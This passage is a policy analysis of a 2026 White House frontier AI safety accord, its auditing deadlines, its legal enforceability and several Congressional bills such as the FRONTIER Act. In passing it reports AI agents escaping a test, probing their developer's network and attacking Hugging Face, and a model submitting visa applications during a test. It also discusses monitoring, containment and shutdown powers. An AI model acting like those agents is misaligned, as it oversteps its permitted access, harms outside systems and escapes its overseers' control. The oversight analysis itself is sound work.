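The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. It centers on four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length.

**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents of that kind. The promise about hacking is the most concrete in the accord, because it names a result. The other controls need only be "robust", and the accord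 gives no measure of robustness. Nor does it state that a company must delay a model found to have a dangerous ability. It is also unclear whether "training and deployment" includes the tests in between, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The company will "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The company decides how much power the team gets. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert about its agents. Another team would have helped only if it had been more willing to stop the test and had the authority to do so.

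An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". This standard narrows the check considerably, because the company decides what it intends. If a developer planned to read its agents' activity records every Friday, an auditor could pass that control after confirming that staff did so, even though an attack like the one on Hugging Face can begin and end between reviews. TechSpot noted that companies apparently do not have to publish the findings.

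An independent **board committee** receives reports from the auditors and the people who run the controls, and makes sure problems are fixed. This could be the most useful of the four promises, since directors might have taken the OpenAI employees' warnings about poor monitoring more seriously than the executives reportedly did. But directors' independence has limits. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can remove directors who displease him.

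Some of these steps were already in place. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. Press reports differ on how firm the wording is. Free Press Journal writes that companies "must" take these steps, while Mascellino writes that they "should".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This work may overlap with that of the standards authority three of them were already planning. Trump's formal approval under the Defense Production Act could protect the meetings from antitrust law, but his signature on the accord does not.

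### What "morally binding" means

Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally binding", according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Courts do not normally enforce moral obligations. The accord sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short, but the accord's published text contains none.

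A signatory that ignored the accord would still risk bad publicity and the president's anger. His anger is a serious risk because officials could send the company an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received, although they would need a legal basis other than the accord.

One weakness of relying on the president's displeasure to enforce the accord is that companies can try to stay in his favour. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The gift does not prove that Trump would excuse OpenAI for breaking a promise, but nobody could appeal if he did.

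The accord also contains one sentence about legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." This sets no date and doesn't commit Trump or the companies to supporting a bill. The companies could later cite it in favour of a law that requires no more than they have already promised. Supporters of tougher rules can also cite it, because the president and six chief competitors have now agreed in writing that legislation might be sensible.

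### How Amodei, Sacks and the critics read it

Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". Rugaber and colleagues quote him saying that "the technology has very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Two weeks earlier he had asked governments to require embedded evaluators, but under the accord a company could satisfy its promise with an auditor who visits once and sees what managers choose to show.

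David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely settled. Basu reports that Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks also defended the accord as better than an international agreement, which he did not expect to happen. That is a fair point against waiting for a treaty, but it is not an argument against an act of Congress.

Outside critics mostly attacked the lack of independence. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society welcomed the pledge but objected that the companies had written the principles and would hire the auditor. Toby Walsh, of the UNSW AI Institute in Sydney, asked, "What other trillion-dollar industry marks its own homework?" *Human Resources Director* relayed both men's comments from Al Jazeera. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation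 and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

Financial auditing offers an answer to Walsh's question, because every company on the American stock market chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. That system failed badly at the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from it in 2000 and approved misleading accounts. Congress kept private auditors, but in 2002 it created a public board that inspects them and can punish them, and it required them to answer to independent directors. The accord copies this last requirement, but nobody yet inspects the auditors of AI models, and a firm that is lenient with its client risks little beyond its reputation.

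The accord also had defenders outside the industry. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. A flexible promise suits a field where nobody yet knows which controls work best, and companies can change their methods faster than legislators can amend a statute. But that flexibility is less useful if outsiders can't see which methods the companies chose.

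### The task force and its deadlines

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name an official to oversee it. A task force of officials, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, took on the work. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how the government supervises an industry's self-regulator.

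Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the vice chairs as Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its progress with Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, and Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, so it is unlikely to treat the dates as optional.

The task force first acted in October, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. But a task force has no power of its own to require this. The president could have made reporting compulsory under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as Biden apparently did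 in 2023.

The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work, until about 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and agreed on the following.

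| Deadline | Promise | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
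| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord | Board committee |

The dates are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the order is odd, because auditors are due to be named a month before the standards they will need. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit. The standards are "internal", so there could be six different minimums, and a company that wanted an easy audit could set a low one.

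The companies choose their auditors. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "hire" the auditor, which implies that they also pay. Neither the accord nor the statement names an acceptable firm or sets qualifications. A good auditor would need technical skill and access to unreleased models, and few organisations have experience of this work. METR and Redwood Research gained some experience at OpenAI in the summer, but OpenAI decided what they could investigate, and a company could restrict an auditor it hires in the same way.

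If a company misses a date, the accord provides no fine, no suspension and no procedure for declaring a breach, and the board meeting is only an "aim". The task force could complain in public or set a new date. The accord sets no dates for a company that refused to sign, or for the hypothetical Northgate.

### Could breaking the promise break the law?

Consumer law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could join Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme, by promising to protect Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members or to follow the rules. Likewise, an AI company could not defend a false claim by pointing out that the accord was voluntary.

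Missing a deadline would probably not be enough for the FTC to prove deception. A company that meant to hire an auditor by 31 December but failed would have broken a promise without necessarily deceiving anyone. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never intended to hire one, or if it announced in January that it had met all the accord's terms when it had not. The specific promises matter most because investigators can check whether a company hired an auditor, whereas a judge might dismiss "robust" as a vague boast.

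The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and the accord helps with that. Its opening principle is that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". According to TechSpot, Zuckerberg said afterwards that the accord was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. A company's lawyers would reply that no reasonable customer relies on an agreement the president called only morally binding.

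Even a successful FTC case would normally end in an order without a fine, and it would not result in a criminal conviction. Ferguson would also have to approve a case about a pact that his own task force administers. He would know the facts well but might not want to publicize the pact's failure.

State attorneys general have no such conflict. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, although the statements were not ordinary advertisements. California's SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer that falsely claims to have a working audit might therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million. However, a company that says nothing about its progress makes no false statement for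 these laws to punish.

### The promises of 2023

AI companies had made safety promises to the White House before. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave President Biden eight voluntary commitments. These included testing models before release with help from outside experts, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks, and publishing reports on what their models could and could not do. By the summer of 2024, sixteen companies had signed them. Musk's company was the only one of the six signatories to Trump's accord that had not signed Biden's commitments.

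In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they didn't disclose, but the public couldn't tell whether they had kept their promise.

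OpenAI had the best record in 2025 of keeping the 2023 commitments, but that did not prevent its agents from escaping a test and attacking Hugging Face a year later. The commitments covered testing but did not say how to contain a model during a test.

Trump's accord improves on the 2023 commitments by dealing directly with models that break into other systems and by assigning the checking to auditors and directors. The 2023 commitments left companies largely to report on themselves. The accord is weaker on openness because it does not require public reports. Biden also followed the 2023 commitments within about three months with a reporting requirement, which Trump later ended. The commitments remained, and in June 2026 OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* still counted them among the existing building blocks of a safety framework.

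### The accord and the posts of 14 September

Politically, the accord follows what Trump wrote on 14 September. He had rejected new safety rules, and the accord contains none. Earlier on the day he signed it, he promised never to "stifle" AI and again refused to support guardrails. He had also presented himself as the control on the industry, which fits an agreement that only he can enforce.

The accord is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the alarm was a hoax, since six companies and the president would have little need to promise controls on hacking and biological threats if the dangers were imaginary. It also weakens his claim that existing powers suffice. If the government already had enough regulatory power, officials could have ordered developers to set up safety teams and admit auditors. Instead, they asked for promises and took another nine weeks to add dates. The sentence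 about future laws implies that existing law does not require these steps.

Trump's best defence is that his power produced the promises. Companies often accept voluntary limits because they fear something worse, and after June these companies knew what the Commerce Department could do, which may explain why some of them signed. But if the reports about Zuckerberg are right, one of the companies wrote the terms, and Amodei asked for stricter ones without getting them. A government with tremendous power could have insisted on a published audit, or at least on a penalty for missing the deadline.

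## Bills in Congress that would add new powers

The accord left open whether its promises would become law, which is for Congress to decide. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bills that would regulate frontier developers are useful evidence on Trump's claim, because sponsors have little reason to draft a power they think the government already has. The most detailed of these is the FRONTIER Act, short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

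### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Press reports use several names for one project by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In early June they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad document that covered job training, AI literacy and international standards as well as frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society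 and labour groups.

The sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting comments. They reworked the draft's "Commerce-focused portions" into a separate bill with narrower limits on state law, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. They introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the company favoured Obernolte and Trahan's framework, referring to the same project.

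Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam also sponsored the bill in the House. OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. Houchin called the attack the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

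The text was not final, so some of the July terms may have changed. In August Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported.

### Who would have to do what

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

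| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
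| Very large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed verifier continuing access |

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would receive the reports and write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets developers set their own standards.

The bill would not create a licence, so a developer could publish its report and release the model on the same day, without waiting for anyone to read the report. The administration's voluntary review lets officials examine models earlier, but only if the developers agree.

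The bill would change incident reporting more. Unlike SB 53, it counts any "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI might have had to tell the Commerce Department about the agents its staff found probing the company's own network in June, well before the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that agents still inside the company's network were under control.

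The FRONTIER Act would create a reporting duty that only Congress could repeal, and a company that ignored it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The nearest existing power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden apparently used to demand regular reports, but a president can drop such a demand, as Trump did. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue over violations. But if the US attorney general sued the same company over the same violation, the state would have to put its case on hold. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle cheaply.

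The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may one day be as dangerous as the best models of 2026. Only Congress could extend the law to cover such a model.

### Checking the promises and checking the risk

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would have access to the relevant records, staff and systems. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The White House accord includes a promise to hire an outside auditor, which is the closest thing the government has now, but it contains none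 of these requirements. The FTC can also demand audits, but only in a settlement or order after it has accused a company of wrongdoing.

The compliance audit has the same limit as the accord, because a company can fully comply with an inadequate plan. For the largest developers, the bill adds an "independent verification organization", a body licensed by the under secretary that would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and would also cover models used only internally. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. Of the proposals described here, this one comes closest to the embedded evaluators that Amodei wanted.

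The verifier would apply an unusual standard, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce benefits worth $400 billion and sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $500 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of five, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about the same model. The test also lets large benefits to customers offset a risk to people who never agreed to take it.

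Verifiers would have some reason to be careful, because the under secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that approved inadequate precautions. But victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have thought nobody would become a verifier if missing one flaw could bankrupt them.

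Under the bill, the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2026, these developers might not have needed a verifier until the middle of 2028.

### An order to stop a model

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the power that existing law most clearly lacks. The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available.

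An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue it, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons.
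4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could mean ten years in prison. The criminal penalty would give prosecutors a charge suited to frontier AI development, because they would only have to prove that an executive deliberately defied the order, not that anyone intended a model to attack.

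The closest existing power is the export-control authority used in the letter that took Fable and Mythos 5 offline in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have acted the same afternoon, but he would have had to state the basis for the order, send Congress a copy within three days, and set out the conditions for lifting it. He would also have had to identify a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic could then have argued on legal grounds, rather than just pleaded, that other public models found the same software flaws.

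But the bill would not have got Anthropic to a judge any sooner. Courts could review a provisional order only if a developer claimed that the power itself was unconstitutional. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under the bill they could have begun and ended before any judge looked at the evidence. Anthropic would mainly have gained the right to a hearing inside the department.

The bill would also take some power away from the president by making Section 8 the only way for him or any other federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should stop officials from using an old statute to avoid the hearing, but it leaves a large gap for restrictions based on other risks. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the new limits did not apply.

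The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had called for legislation to replace powers that were "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and gave companies no due process. The bill would address much of that complaint. It would do less about the other concern, that one official makes the decisions, because the president appoints the commerce secretary, who would appoint the under secretary.

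Section 8 would give the government a clear way to stop the hypothetical Northgate if its model passed the computing threshold. The order could cover training and internal use, and would not depend on exports, customers or contracts. But Commerce would first have to find out about the model. Northgate has no revenue, so it would not count as a large developer and would not have to register, hire an auditor or describe its internal risks. It would have to report an incident, but not a dangerous ability that had so far stayed under control.

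An employee could still warn the government, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft had included whistleblower protections, according to FPF. The omission matters most for a company like Northgate, where a worried researcher might be the government's only source of information.

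### What would replace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The ban appears to cover laws already in force, despite the word "new", because the sponsors' summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. California's lawsuit against OpenAI should survive because the bill preserves general laws that do not single out AI developers. Newsom's proposed shutdown power might also survive, since stopping a model is not among the listed areas.

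The new limits cover fewer subjects than the June draft did, but they have no expiry date. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. A developer that now has to follow a published framework in California might therefore not have to follow one anywhere for some months. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the federal one begins.

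Some groups that disliked the draft accepted the change. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and its audits and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. ARI still wanted the sponsors to change the preemption clause.

### The other proposals

**The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar proposal.** Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a plan to address catastrophic risks. Claims Journal described it in mid-September as still taking shape, so it is too early to say which existing power it would resemble. Thune's involvement matters because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor.

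The Center for American Progress groups the **AI Kill Switch Act** with the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to deal with frontier risks and with the administration's improvised controls. The export-control letter would again be the closest existing equivalent to a power to shut down a model. The think tank wants any such power to come with disclosure and access to the courts, and wants the same checks to apply to restrictions on open models.

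**Anthropic's draft bill.** On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FTC's power to seek an injunction is similar, but the FTC has to prove deception or unfairness rather than danger. The court requirement would protect developers from a hostile secretary, and Anthropic has obvious reasons to want that protection. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face can unfold within hours, and the government might need longer than that just to prepare its evidence.

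**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. No existing law grants similar powers, so a president seeking the same result now would have to stretch the Defense Production Act to keep chips or computing time from developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the ban would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

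| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before release | A public report by the time of release | Outside evaluators, who would need no licence | A ban on the listed systems in place of a test |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce secretary, by order | A court, at the government's request | The ban itself, and a pause in advanced development |
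| Court review | After a final order | Before the government can block the model | Unclear |
| Preemption | State rules on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports | Some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause | Unclear |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed; Trahan had announced an updated version | Not law; Anthropic had promised a revision | Not passed |

### The objections and the sponsors' replies

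Cost is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act. Franklin replied that the bill reaches only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and its thresholds support this. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would cost 1.5 percent of the $1 billion that even the smallest company counted as a large developer would have spent on AI in that time. The shortage of people who can do the audits may be a bigger problem than the price, and the bill would require a yearly report to Congress on whether there are enough verifiers.

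The bill should also cause little delay in ordinary cases, because nobody has to approve a release. An emergency order could delay a model for months, but the secretary can already do that with an export-control letter.

The argument about China is stronger. A Chinese developer with American customers might count as a frontier developer under the bill, but the US government could hardly make it open its records to an American auditor. An emergency order would also do little about a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. American companies would therefore have duties that their Chinese rivals could ignore. Houchin answered that the country needs both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries. How much the bill would disadvantage American companies depends on the duty. An audit or an incident report takes very little time away from training a model, while a long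 suspension, or the pause that Sanders and Casar want, would take a great deal.

Almost all of the FRONTIER Act would not apply to start-ups, so it would do little to protect the leading companies from new competitors. Vance's suspicion that large companies want rules to keep out rivals therefore fits some other proposals better. But the bill would give the leading companies relief from the state laws, which may be part of the reason OpenAI supports it. Lehane gave a more modest explanation, saying the company would back "whatever we can get through".

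Peters and Trahan defended that relief as a single national standard. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed something that could pass.

### Trump, the elections and the end of the session

In August Trump told Punchbowl News that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to Reuters reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026). Reuters set the remark beside proposals for compulsory security audits, but the quoted words are about regulation in general. Less than two months later he signed an accord in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors, so he has resisted a law requiring audits rather than audits as such.

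Steve Bannon, a Trump ally and former adviser, disagrees with him, telling Reuters that the risks to national security justified at least a basic regulatory framework. But if Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

The FRONTIER Act did not come close to that stage before the elections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Subramanyam had wanted the committee to take it up in September, and on 16 September *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced an appeal to the House leadership. The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The House was due to leave Washington that day and return after the elections.

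After the November elections, supporters had only a few weeks left to pass a bill. Claims Journal had already called the odds of any AI bill passing in 2026 slim, because members expected to spend that short session on the Pentagon's budget. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed any of these proposals. The annual defence bill could still carry smaller measures, such as the antitrust exemption that senators had reportedly added to it, but attaching a bill as long and disputed as the FRONTIER Act would be much harder.

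Trahan's November summary and Casar's talk of the next Congress suggest that sponsors were already thinking beyond the session. Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and start over in committee, and until January 2029 Trump could veto any that passed.
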